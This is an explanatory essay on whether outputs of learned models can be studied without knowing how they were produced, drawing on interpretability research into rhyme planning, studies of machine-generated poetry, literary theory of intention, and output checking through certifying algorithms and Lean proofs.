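# Can a learned model's outputs be analysed without analysing how they were produced?

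## Outputs, transformations and the two meanings of "formal"

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data rather than on rules a person wrote. Chatbots, image generators, spam filters and programs that sort digitised novels into topics are all learned models. A model's output is whatever it returns, such as a text, an image, a label, a score, a list of topics or a map showing which words occur in similar contexts. People who study these outputs disagree about how much they must also know about how the model produced them. This disagreement exists within both interpretability research and computational humanities. Interpretability researchers try to explain the models, often by reconstructing what happens inside them. Scholars in computational humanities use models to study books, pictures and other cultural material, and since chatbots arrived,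 some also study the text that models generate.

### From input to output

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of language model. They take in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and return new tokens one at a time. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic components, attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information at each position separately. The layers use weights, which are numbers fitted during training that stay the same from one request to the next. The intermediate values that the layers compute, also called activations or hidden states, change with every input.

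After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same request should produce the same answer. More often, the software picks at random according to the probabilities, so ten requests for a poem produce ten different poems.

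A model's weights are set by training, not by hand. A program gives the model a stretch of existing text, compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over a vast quantity of text. Developers usually add further rounds that teach the model to follow instructions, and these also affect the output. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found that models with instruction training generally rhyme better than the same models without it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, explains that models develop their own strategies for solving problems during training. Lindsey and colleagues compare the result to evolution, in which simple principles produce very intricate organisms.

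"How did the model produce this?" can therefore be a question about the single run or about the training, and the word "process" covers both. Suppose that a line of verse ends in "night". An account of the run would trace how information about the sound of an earlier word, "light", reached the point where the model picked a token. An account of the training would describe the poems the model learned from. Neither account supplies the other, and a developer who has every detail of the training procedure may have no idea how the trained network finds a rhyme.

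Schmidt (2016), in *Do Digital Humanists Need to Understand Algorithms?*, distinguishes a transformation, the change that a program makes to its input, from an algorithm, the exact steps that produce the change. Putting names in alphabetical order is a transformation, and programmers have many algorithms for it. A trained network's algorithm in the literal sense (multiply by the weights, add, pass the result on) is known, but it explains almost nothing about any particular rhyme. Researchers want to explain the mechanism, the computation that the fitted weights carry out. Nobody wrote this mechanism, so researchers have to reconstruct it.

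### Two meanings of "formal"

Literary scholars and art historians use "formal analysis" to mean the study of form, such as rhyme, metre, stanza, composition and style, whereas computer scientists associate the phrase with proof. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof, or a proven statistical bound, that an output has some property.

Sonnets show how different the two meanings of "formal" can be. Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, obtained 120 sonnets each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since replaced by newer models. Apart from outliers, every GPT-4 sonnet had exactly 14 lines. GPT-3.5's sonnets had the same median length, but some ran to 55 lines. These findings describe the sonnets' form, but they guarantee nothing about the next sonnet. If 120 independent requests had all produced 14-line sonnets, a statistician could offer a limited guarantee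 that the failure rate was below about 2.5%, with 95% confidence, provided that later requests resembled the earlier ones. A filter that discards any poem without exactly 14 lines gives a stronger guarantee, because every poem that passes has 14 lines, whichever model wrote it.

Some properties are formal in both senses. Schmidt observes that anyone can understand what it means for a list to be in order without knowing which routine ordered it, and a reader can also verify the order by going down the list. But neither sense of the word settles whether an investigator may ignore the process. Anyone can find a rhyme scheme by reading the text. A guarantee can be based on a check of the output, as with the line counter or a program that checks mathematical proofs, or on a proof about the model, which requires somebody to know what the model computes.

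### What investigators do and what they claim

Output-only analysis studies a given set of outputs without running the model again or looking inside it. Input-output testing also leaves the model's internals unexamined, but it runs the model on chosen inputs and compares the outputs. Walsh and colleagues used this second method, combining 24 forms and styles, about 40 subjects and three wordings of the request to collect 2,880 poems from each model. Because they had set the requests, they could tell when the models returned rhymed quatrains instead of what was requested. GPT-4 answered one request for a limerick, which normally has five lines, with five quatrains. A reader who had only the poem would have seen competent quatrains, with no sign that the request was for a limerick.

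Researchers usually look inside a model because, as Anthropic puts it, there are limits to what anyone can learn by talking to it. Internal analysis either examines or alters the model's weights or intermediate values, and the two support different conclusions. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict something, such as the upcoming rhyme word, from the intermediate values at one position in the text. If it succeeds, the information is present there. Activation patching replaces those values with values saved from a run on another prompt. If the output then shifts towards the other prompt's output, the model was using the information. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) applies both methods to rhyming couplets because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use when it writes what follows.

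An investigator can also study the training, meaning the data and procedure that shaped the weights. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) draw on earlier work to suggest a possible reason why planning appears late. During the main phase of training, the model always receives the correct preceding words, even where its own choice would have been wrong, so a failure to prepare for a later word may add little to its measured error. They do not test this explanation.

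Researchers use these methods to make three kinds of claim. The first kind is about the output, meaning the text or image itself. The second is about the material, meaning whatever the researcher ran the model on or, for a chatbot, the writing it learned from. For example, a historian who runs a topic-modelling program over ten thousand newspapers wants to learn about the newspapers, and uses the list of topics only as evidence. She is especially at risk of being misled by artefacts, which are patterns that the method introduced into the output and that are absent from the material. The third kind of claim is about the model, either its tendencies, such as often writing quatrains, or its mechanism.

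### One quatrain, three claims

Suppose a language model returns a four-line poem whose lines end in "light", "stone", "night" and "alone". The statement "this rhymes ABAB" is about the output, and a reader can check it by ear. To check thousands of poems, Walsh and colleagues used the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which lists the sounds of English words. The statement still depends on a standard for what counts as a rhyme. Pronunciation varies between kinds of English, the dictionary misses some valid rhymes, and Hanna and Ameisen's results differ considerably depending on whether they count pairs that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". These difficulties concern English and the definition of rhyme, so knowing more about the model would not remove them.

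"English verse usually rhymes" is a claim about the material, and the quatrain is very poor evidence for it. Several thousand more quatrains from the model would not help much. In Walsh and colleagues' comparison, on average 65% of the lines in a GPT-4 poem rhymed, against 29% in a sample of about 3,700 poems from the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. Quatrains made up 60% of GPT-4's stanzas and 17% of the human ones. Anyone who inferred the habits of English-language poets from the model's verse would overestimate their use of both rhyme and quatrains. The human sample is also skewed, since it over-represents prestigious poetry, and its mixture of forms differs from that of the model's poems. That difference in forms cannot explain everything, because every aubade and pastoral from the two models contained at least one end rhyme, though neither form requires any. The quatrain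 does support the weaker claim that the model learned from writing that included rhymed verse.

The claim "this model plans its rhymes" is about the model, and a single poem cannot establish even a habit. Bajohr (2025), in *Surface Reading LLMs*, reports an objection by Fabian Offert and Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal, who compare judging a model from one output to judging the fairness of a die from one throw. Bajohr agrees, but adds that a series of outputs can show a style that no single output reveals. Planning is harder to establish than style because a model could produce the same line in two ways. It might improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it might settle on a candidate word beforehand and compose the line towards it.

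Lindsey and colleagues looked for the difference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of 2024. They approximated part of its computation with 30 million "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable concept each. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for another candidate, "habit", were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features and injecting one for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers did it at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. This is good causal evidence for planning, but the researchers report that they found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their tool missed these features in the other poems or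 the model does not always plan.

Other models differ in how they write rhymes. Ma and Rui tested three families of openly available models, the largest with 70 billion weights. In the biggest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Yet patching the line break redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where the rate reached 63% at the best layer. The others kept relying on the last word of the first line. The main patching figures come from only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is wide. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four smaller models, with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights. Replacing all values at the line break with those from a poem on a different rhyme redirected the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets this as a limit on where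 the Claude result applies, not as a refutation of it.

Maar and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about small models, reporting planning in all 23 models they tested, from 1 billion weights upwards. The two groups disagree partly because they count different things as planning. Maar and colleagues intervened at the line break or at the last word of the first line, whichever worked better, but a model that only looked back at that word when it needed a rhyme would presumably respond to the same intervention. They also ran a test that requires no access to the model's internals. They removed the first line and the final rhyme word, let the model complete what was left, and found that it produced a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance would predict. This suggests that the words in the middle of the line already favour its ending. Hanna and Ameisen also require that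 the intervening words prepare for the rhyme, and they found little sign of this in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. They could steer the larger ones towards a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words written under steering made that rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. Whether a model plans its rhymes therefore depends on the model and on the definition of planning, which researchers have not yet agreed on, and an ABAB rhyme scheme in the output is compatible with either answer.

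### Where opinions divide

There are four positions on how these distinctions bear on the question. Bajohr holds that what models write deserves study as something people read, with equal attention to the surface and to what lies beneath it. A second view is that a check or a proof can establish that an output has some property without any account of how the model produced it. Schmidt holds that scholars must understand the transformation and its assumptions but need not understand the algorithm. Others maintain that investigators must examine the process itself, at least for claims that go beyond the output.

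The positions differ on three points. The first is how far the patterns in an output come from the model rather than from the material under study. The second is what to make of underdetermination, where the evidence fits several incompatible accounts equally well, as when different processes produce identical outputs. The third is practical: whether investigators with access to the inside of a model find out more than those without it.

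## The case for studying outputs as objects in their own right

Literary critics disagreed about whether to consider an author's intention when judging a text long before machines could write. In the 1940s, many of them judged a poem by asking what the poet had set out to do and whether he had managed it. Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, argued that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a work. If the poet succeeded, the poem already shows what he was trying to do, and if he failed, the critic has to search outside the poem for an intention that never took effect. They compared judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine, where the only demand is that it work. They added that a poem belongs to the public because it is made of language, which is public.

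Wimsatt and Beardsley's distinction between internal and external evidence carries over to learned models quite well. Internal evidence is what a reader can find in the poem's words and syntax, with the help of dictionaries and other literature. External evidence concerns how or why the poet wrote it. Wimsatt and Beardsley use a line by John Donne, "Moving of th'earth brings harmes and feares", to show how accurate external evidence can mislead. A critic who knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy took the line to mean the earth's motion round the sun. But that motion is smooth and never stops, while the people in the poem reckon what the moving "did and meant", as they would after an earthquake. For a poem by a chatbot, the external evidence would include the user's request, the training data and the weights.

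The argument doesn't fully cover machine text. The 1946 essay is about judging a poem's worth, and Wimsatt specified only some twenty years later that he and Beardsley had also meant interpretation. They exempt practical messages, which succeed only if the reader correctly infers what the sender intended, so the argument applies more easily to a chatbot's sonnet than to its advice on a tax form. They also assumed that a "designing intellect" causes every poem. They denied that critics should use its intentions as a standard, but they did not consider poems without such an intellect.

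A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group, an email list on digital scholarship, argues that if a poem's meaning is in the words on the page, an AI-generated poem can be analysed in the same way as a human one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023) argue that people approach generated work with the same kinds of aesthetic judgment that they bring to art. They caution that people have no innate ability to interpret art. Art historians and critics developed the procedure over time for their own purposes, and it may not suit a new medium.

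A more recent source of the position is "surface reading", which Stephen Best and Sharon Marcus proposed in 2009. They were answering critics who assumed that the real meaning of a text is always hidden and that the obvious reading must be wrong. As Bajohr presents them, they wanted critics to take seriously what is plainly in a text before trying to expose anything beneath it. They define surfaces partly as the location of patterns "within and across texts", and the patterns across texts matter most for language models.

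### Surface integrity

Bajohr finds that scholars who study AI critically also look behind its outputs. Some ask whether the systems can understand anything, others trace the historical ideas built into them, and others examine the data, labour and money that sustain them. Media scholars had earlier treated ordinary software similarly. Espen Aarseth, for example, separated the strings stored in a program from the strings shown to a reader, and used the stored strings to explain the displayed ones. Bajohr accepts that all this work is indispensable, but he objects that it can explain away a new kind of writing before anyone has read it.

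He uses "surface integrity" for the idea that a model's outputs are sites of meaning and feeling in their own right, as well as products of a technical system and symptoms of a social one. He starts with outputs for two main reasons. First, they are what people encounter, including people with no interest in the theory of AI, so a critic can discuss them with others. Second, nobody can picture the inner workings, which involve spaces with thousands of dimensions, and a person who follows the mathematics of a network may still have no feel for what it will write.

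Bajohr compares this feel for a model's style to seamanship. Sailors learn to anticipate a swell without solving the equations of fluid dynamics, and solving them doesn't teach a physicist to sail. The comparison is persuasive, but sailors find out when they have misjudged the sea, while readers may never learn that their impression of a model's style was wrong. There is some evidence that the skill is real. Bajohr cites Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer, who found in 2025 that people who often use ChatGPT for writing can accurately detect AI-generated text.

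These readers have learned to recognise what Bajohr calls a style. He defines style as the unity across a series of outputs produced under similar conditions, even though no two are the same. This definition accommodates Offert and Dhaliwal's objection to single examples. Scholars often define style as a choice between equivalent ways of saying something, which seems to require someone who chooses. Bajohr's definition avoids this older problem because outputs can resemble each other without anyone choosing. However, he sees a difficulty in speaking of a model's "default" style, since small changes in the wording of a request can shift the register of the reply.

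His first example is a blog post about a 1978 *Nancy* comic strip in which a boy named Sluggo works at a fishing store and says in a Bronx accent that "they pay me in woims". Most speakers of American English would hear "worms", but the post, which looked machine-written, speculated at length that "woims" might refer to work-life balance, to a joke on Reddit or to "warm coins" with the sounds swapped. Bajohr calls this referential drift, in which a word loses its connection to any particular thing and the text keeps commenting on what it might mean without settling on a meaning.

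He then offers two explanations from beneath the surface and gives neither priority. The technical one is that GPT-4o has a single token for "worms" but splits "woims" into "wo" and "ims", so it has to infer the meaning from the surrounding words. The economic one is that websites earn advertising money from long pages full of search terms, and human writers produced similar filler before AI did. The technical explanation is weaker than it looks, because Bajohr concedes that most current models, and probably GPT-3, would connect "woims" with "worms". If GPT-4o splits the word and still makes the connection, the splitting alone cannot cause the failure.

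Bajohr also points out a more serious weakness in the example. He doesn't know which model wrote the post, how much someone edited it, or even whether a model was involved, and the original version is no longer online. He therefore concedes that a reader of machine text must know that it is machine text. How much this matters depends on the claim. A critic can describe the post's referential drift without knowing who wrote it. But a critic who wants to describe how language models write needs texts that language models wrote, and identifying them by their style would be circular.

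For his second example, Bajohr therefore used a text whose origin he knew, his own novel *(Berlin, Miami)*, published in German in 2023. He made it with GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that he trained further on four German novels. Bajohr is arguing against the literary theorist Angus Fletcher, who claims that language models cannot narrate because narrative depends on cause and effect and statistical systems capture only correlations. Bajohr objects that Fletcher reaches this conclusion without examining anything a model has written.

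Bajohr reads the novel using the distinction in linguistics between cohesion and coherence. Cohesion is the linking of sentences through grammar, vocabulary and repeated elements, and coherence is the sense they make together. The novel has too much cohesion and too little coherence. Its sentences flow and its characters recur, but the connections between events are weak or contradictory. Readers still fill in the missing links, as they do to some degree with any novel, so Bajohr concludes that the text is not simply a non-narrative either.

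Fletcher could reply that he predicted exactly these weak causal connections. But the novel casts doubt on his final inference, that a system without causal reasoning produces text without narrative, because narrative also depends on what readers do. The novel shows little about how well language models in general tell stories, because Bajohr chose the training texts himself, GPT-J is far weaker than current models, and he describes the project as artistic research, without the controls of an experiment.

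Both examples fit his view that surface and depth deserve equal attention. He expects readers of machine text to know something about the systems that produce it, and he objects only to the assumption that the underlying explanation is all that counts.

### What counting establishes

Measuring stylistic features can confirm or correct an impression of a style across more poems than anyone could read, although Bajohr doubts that any list of such features captures the whole impression. In an early example from 2024, Walsh and colleagues found at least one end rhyme in about 90% of the poems they collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 65% of the human ones. In a smaller sample that they annotated by hand, over 60% of the models' poems and just under 40% of the human ones had a mainly iambic metre, which alternates unstressed and stressed syllables. Either "echo" or "whisper" appeared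 in 75% of GPT-4's poems. Walsh and colleagues describe rhymed iambic quatrains as the models' default mode.

Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, added a historical comparison. He generated 15,018 poems with nine models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, using 22 prompts. Eight prompts asked for rhyme or a typically rhymed style, eight asked for unrhymed verse, and six, such as "Write a poem", did not specify either. He compared these with 1,000 poems per half-century from the Chadwyck-Healey collections of published verse, by poets born between 1600 and 2000. A program counted a poem as rhymed if at least 40% of its lines rhymed exactly with another line in the same stanza. Heuser checked the program against human labels for 1,000 poems. Of the poems it marked as rhymed, 88% were, and it identified 90% of all the rhymed poems.

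| Poems | Share that rhyme |
|---|---|
| Human, three centuries before the late nineteenth | 84–91% |
| Human, late nineteenth century | 70% |
| Human, early twentieth century | 14% |
| Human, postwar poets | 4% |
| Models, prompts that leave rhyme open | 93–99% |
| Models, prompts for unrhymed verse | 53% on average |

By this measure the models rhyme more often than poets did in any of the periods. The average for unrhymed verse covers rates from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro. It also depends partly on whether the models know which forms normally don't rhyme, because only five of the eight prompts explicitly ruled out rhyme. The others asked for free verse, blank verse or the style of Walt Whitman. Every model except the ChatGPT ones produced rhymed poems when asked for blank verse, which Heuser attributes to unfamiliarity with the form. Even so, a model that followed these prompts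 as well as a competent poet should have produced hardly any rhymed poems.

Heuser also tested the models without mentioning rhyme. He gave them the first five lines of 5,823 historical poems and asked them to complete each poem at its original length. He then removed completions that resembled the real poem, since the model might have memorised it. In the remaining 8,571 completions, the models rhymed less when the opening came from a modern poem, so they responded to the opening's style. But they all rhymed significantly more than postwar poets. The excess was largest for Claude and smallest for ChatGPT.

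These results partly answer Bajohr's worry about default styles. The wording of a request clearly matters, but a habit that persists across so many wordings is not just a response to one of them. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, went further by having 19 models write the requests, which combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects. They ran the resulting 70,680 different prompts on 16 openly available models, producing about 1.1 million poems. The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of the poems from every model. Other habits were specific to one family of models. "Plea" appeared in between 26% and 53% of the poems from Google's Gemma 3 models, but in no more than 2% of the poems from any other model. Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". These habits are styles in Bajohr's sense, and counting them shows both what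 the models share and how they differ.

The models also repeat rhymes. For each model, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all the rhymes counted, compared with 12% in a set of 1,442 human poems. Some of this gap may come from the difference in collection size, because a larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs. The models had alternatives, since even the one with the smallest repertoire used 9,817 different rhyming pairs within two lines of each other. Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy for this reason, though the word describes only the pattern in the poems, not its cause.

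None of these findings required access to a model's internals. They are claims about the outputs and the models' tendencies, and the poems are the right evidence for both. The findings do not automatically extend to a model's abilities. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) reports that language models that write rhymed verse well are poor at recognising it. They missed rhymes that are spelled differently, such as "praise" and "days", and grouped words such as "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which share a final letter but not a sound. A critic who inferred from a well-rhymed sonnet that the model could recognise rhymes would be wrong, or would at least need a separate test. For the same reason, researchers who count rhymes have good reason to use a pronouncing dictionary rather than a chatbot.

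Some oddities in a model's output make sense only if you know how the text was produced. Matthews and Hamilton found the words "unwavsystem" and "donsystem" in poems by the OLMo models. They suggest that the model had picked the token "system" where an apostrophe belonged, in "unwav'ring" and "don't". Other strange words, such as "eting" and "oes", came from hyphens that a different model had inserted in "fle-eting" and "ech-oes". Without this information, a critic might have credited the models with inventing words.

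### An agreed pattern and a disputed cause

Models' overuse of rhyme is well established, but its cause is still unclear, and Heuser's own results on the cause are mixed. He tested whether the models had learned from too much rhymed poetry, and concludes that the composition of the training data cannot explain the overuse. Walsh, Preus and Maria Antoniak had estimated in an earlier study that GPT-4 had probably memorised 41% of their sample of published poems, which suggests that its training data includes a lot of well-known verse. Heuser searched for lines of poetry in Dolma, the public dataset used to train OLMo2, and checked which poems the closed models could complete from memory. The poems he found in this way were not noticeably more likely to rhyme than the poems he didn't find.

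The test doesn't quite support this conclusion. It shows that the training data did not favour rhymed poems over unrhymed ones from the same collections. But most of the older poems in the Chadwyck-Healey collections rhyme. If the training data contained a representative sample of them, most of that sample would rhyme, and Heuser's comparison would still show no difference. The comparison also leaves out song lyrics, greeting-card verse and amateur poems posted online. These may rhyme far more than contemporary published poetry, and a model trained on the web has presumably seen a lot of them.

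In his other test, Heuser compared two versions of Llama 3.1, a base model that had gone through only the main phase of training and one that had also received instruction training. When they completed poems by postwar poets, the base model rhymed about 10% of the time and the instruction-trained one about 60%. The poets themselves rhymed 4% of the time, so most of the excess in this test appeared after the main phase of training. Maar and colleagues reported a related finding, that instruction training improves rhyming, but they measured how well models rhyme when they are supposed to, whereas Heuser measured how often they rhyme when the preceding lines may give them no reason to.

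This result fits poorly with some of Heuser's broader claims. He describes the preference for rhyme as intrinsic to how these systems process aesthetic form, and as part of a general tendency towards regular and idealised versions of culture. If the preference were intrinsic to language models, the base model should also show it strongly. Heuser does call instruction training one contributing mechanism, which is a safer reading. But he compared only one pair of models, and his test cannot separate the effects of the several procedures used in the later rounds of training. Matthews and Hamilton's much larger collection does not help here, because every model in it had received instruction training.

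Jill Walker Rettberg, a scholar of digital culture, separates two possible causes of what Heuser calls "idealisation". In the main phase of training, a model learns what is typical of the texts that people describe as poems, which she calls "normalisation". In the later rounds, people judge what the model writes, and it learns that a rhyming couplet looks like a poem to them. Rettberg first thought "normalisation" was the better word for the whole process, but a discussion group persuaded her that "idealisation" may fit if it means that the model idealises the reactions it has learned from human judges rather than the poems in its training data.

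Heuser's comparison of the two Llama versions favours Rettberg's account, though neither Heuser nor Rettberg has examined the judgments the developers collected. Researchers could run the same prompts on versions of a model saved after each round of training, and check whether the judges preferred rhymed poems. If the rate of rhyme rose before any human judgments entered the training, that would count against Rettberg's explanation. Neither test involves looking inside the network, but both require information about the training that finished poems alone cannot provide.

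The cause matters less to someone who only wants to describe the poems than to someone who uses outputs as evidence about something else. Heuser also prompted 12 models to act as an editor at the publisher Random House and recall its authors and their race for given years between 1950 and 2000. About half of the authors in the resulting lists were white, when the true figure was 90–95%. A historian who took the lists as a record of publishing would be badly misled. Heuser interprets them as another case of idealisation, in which the outputs depict the past as closer to present values than it was. That may be right, but the prompt listed three options for each author's race, "White", "Black" and "Person of Color", which could have encouraged a more even spread. Changing the prompt would be a simple way to test this.

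### Whether unintended text has a meaning

A more radical objection is that a model's output contains nothing to interpret. It draws on "Against Theory" (1982), in which Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine someone walking along a beach who finds a stanza by Wordsworth written in the sand. A wave then washes up and leaves the next stanza behind as it recedes. If the walker decides that the marks are an accident, Knapp and Michaels argue, she should also decide that they only resemble words. For them, what a text means and what its author intended are the same thing, so a text without an author has no meaning. Wimsatt and Beardsley's advice to set the author's intention aside would then make no sense.

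*Critical Inquiry*, which had published the article, returned to the subject in 2023 with "Again Theory", an online forum introduced by Matthew Kirschenbaum. The forum's subtitle refers to "stochastic parrots", a term for language models that stresses how they string words together without any understanding. If the objection succeeds, it threatens interpretation more than counting. A reader can count lines and check for rhymes even in marks left by a wave, so Heuser's percentages would still hold. But Bajohr's claim that outputs are sites of meaning would fail, unless meaning can arise in the reading alone.

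The comparison with the wave is also not very close. A wave that leaves a stanza behind is an astonishing coincidence, whereas a language model produces readable English every time, because its developers fitted it to an enormous amount of writing by people who did mean something. Both the developers and the user also intend it to produce readable text. Knapp and Michaels could correctly reply that none of these people intended this particular sentence, so the objection depends on whether a sentence can mean anything if nobody intended it.

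Leif Weatherby, a literary scholar, argues in *Language Machines* (2025) that a language model can produce language in the full sense, whether or not it thinks. He draws on structuralism, the theory that a sign gets its meaning from its differences from other signs, not from a direct link to a thing or a thought. On his account, a model captures enough of this system of signs by learning how words relate to one another across a huge body of text. He criticises "remainder humanism", the habit of defining human beings by whatever machines cannot yet do. Bajohr takes a similar but more cautious view. He has described the meaning of model-written text as "dumb meaning", meaning that is real but limited to associations between words, without a causal connection to the things they name.

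Heuser disagrees with Knapp and Michaels for another reason. In a longer article on the same experiments, he argues that individual generated texts do lack meaning, but because they lack a history rather than an author. A sonnet written in 1590 responded to other sonnets, patrons and readers of its time. A generated sonnet combines features of several centuries and belongs to none of them. This is puzzling, because a particular company's model wrote the poem in a particular year. Heuser's own method of comparing the models' verse with historical verse also seems to give the poem a place in history.

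Weatherby has the stronger argument about ordinary sentence meaning. If a model returns the sentence "The bridge is closed", any reader of English knows what would make it true, even if nobody has asserted it. Philosophers of language commonly distinguish between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it. Knapp and Michaels reject this distinction, which commits them to saying that the reader only seems to understand the sentence. The distinction also limits interpretation. A critic can report that a generated poem repeats a phrase from Wordsworth, that the phrase is melancholy and that it clashes with the next line. But calling the repetition an allusion, or the clash ironic, usually means saying that somebody did it on purpose.

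A critic who entirely ignores how a text was produced can't use Weatherby's reply. The marks on the beach and the model's poem could have exactly the same words. Weatherby can treat them differently only because he knows that water made one and a system fitted to human writing made the other, and because he has a view about what such a system learns.

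## Checking an output without knowing how it was made

A completed sudoku is correct if every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. Anyone can check this in a few minutes, whether a person solved the puzzle or a chatbot guessed. The grid's correctness doesn't depend on its origin, though whether a text means anything may. Some outputs of learned models also have properties that an investigator can establish without access to the model.

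### Answers that come with a witness

Most programs return only an answer, which the user has to trust. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) describes this as an easily verified proof that no bug has corrupted that particular answer. The user, or a separate program called a checker, examines the input, the answer and the witness together. If the witness proves the answer correct for that input, the answer can be relied on even if the program that produced it has bugs.

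Suppose a scholar has a list of which characters in a novel are enemies, and wants to know whether she can divide the characters into two camps with no enemies in the same camp. An ordinary program answers only yes or no. If a certifying program answers yes, it also returns the two camps, and she can check against her list that they separate every pair of enemies. If it answers no, it also returns a loop of an odd number of characters, in which each is the enemy of the next and the last is the enemy of the first. The smallest such loop is three characters who are all enemies of each other. She would have to alternate camps around the loop, which would put the last character in the same camp as the first, even though they are enemies. Mehlhorn, in a talk also called *Certifying Algorithms*, presents this problem as colouring a network with two colours, and notes that a simple change to the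 standard algorithm produces both kinds of witness.

The idea is much older than the name. One of Mehlhorn's historical examples is the extended version of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 84 and 30, it returns 6 and the multipliers −1 and 3, which satisfy 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. The user can prove that 6 is correct without repeating the steps that found it. The user first confirms that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

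Mehlhorn requires that a valid witness exist only when the answer is right, that an elementary argument show that the witness proves the answer right, and that the witness be trivial to check. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues point out in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that the checker is usually much simpler than the original program, yet it is all the user has to trust. Researchers can therefore prove the checker correct even when the original program is too complicated for such a proof. Mehlhorn adds that the owner may keep the program secret and publish only the checker. He was discussing ordinary programs, but the same arrangement would suit a company that doesn't want to release its model.

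Unlike a certifying algorithm, a learned model is not guaranteed to return a valid witness. It may return a wrong answer with a faulty witness, or no witness at all. The checker rejects these cases, so the answers that pass are as secure as those of a certifying algorithm, but the user is not guaranteed an answer every time.

### What Lean checks

Mathematical proofs extend this approach to much more general statements. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small part of Lean, the kernel, takes a formal statement and its proof and checks whether each step follows by Lean's rules from axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, or from definitions and theorems it has already checked. The proof is therefore a witness for the statement, with the kernel as its checker.

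The kernel receives no information about who wrote the proof. A valid proof remains valid even if its author misunderstood it or found it by trial and error, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends only on the conclusion, the premises and the rules. Mathematicians apply the same principle when they check a proof from a dead colleague's notes line by line.

The user still has to trust a few things. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add axioms that make a false statement provable. Both are easy to detect, because Lean warns about gaps and can list every axiom a proof depends on. The kernel itself could contain a bug, but independent checkers can recheck the same proof. None of these precautions involves studying the model that wrote the proof.

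### The manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026. They covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an unreleased internal model. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) found that the company gave the prompts for only the same ten. For nearly all of the manuscripts, outsiders could therefore study little except the output.

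About 42% of OpenAI's main results came with a complete Lean proof. Infobae's round-up of mathematicians' reactions, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), still gave that figure at the end of November. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. A faithful formal proof would have exposed the error, because the step with the wrong sign would not have followed from the previous one. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal in research mathematics.

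The mathematicians quoted by Infobae disagreed about the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and worries mainly about the proofs that nobody has verified in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so poor that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of the citations in the manuscripts he looked at. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on a favourite problem. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

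Bauerschmidt's reaction shows why the source of a proof normally matters. Checking a long proof can take weeks, so mathematicians use an author's reputation to decide which ones to check. With a Lean proof, they don't need this shortcut to decide whether a theorem is true, but the proof doesn't show whether the theorem is worth understanding.

A formal check does not show that the work is new. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August, all with formal proofs. Experts who spoke to Scientific American found that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly. The Lean kernel cannot detect this, because borrowing an argument does not make a proof invalid.

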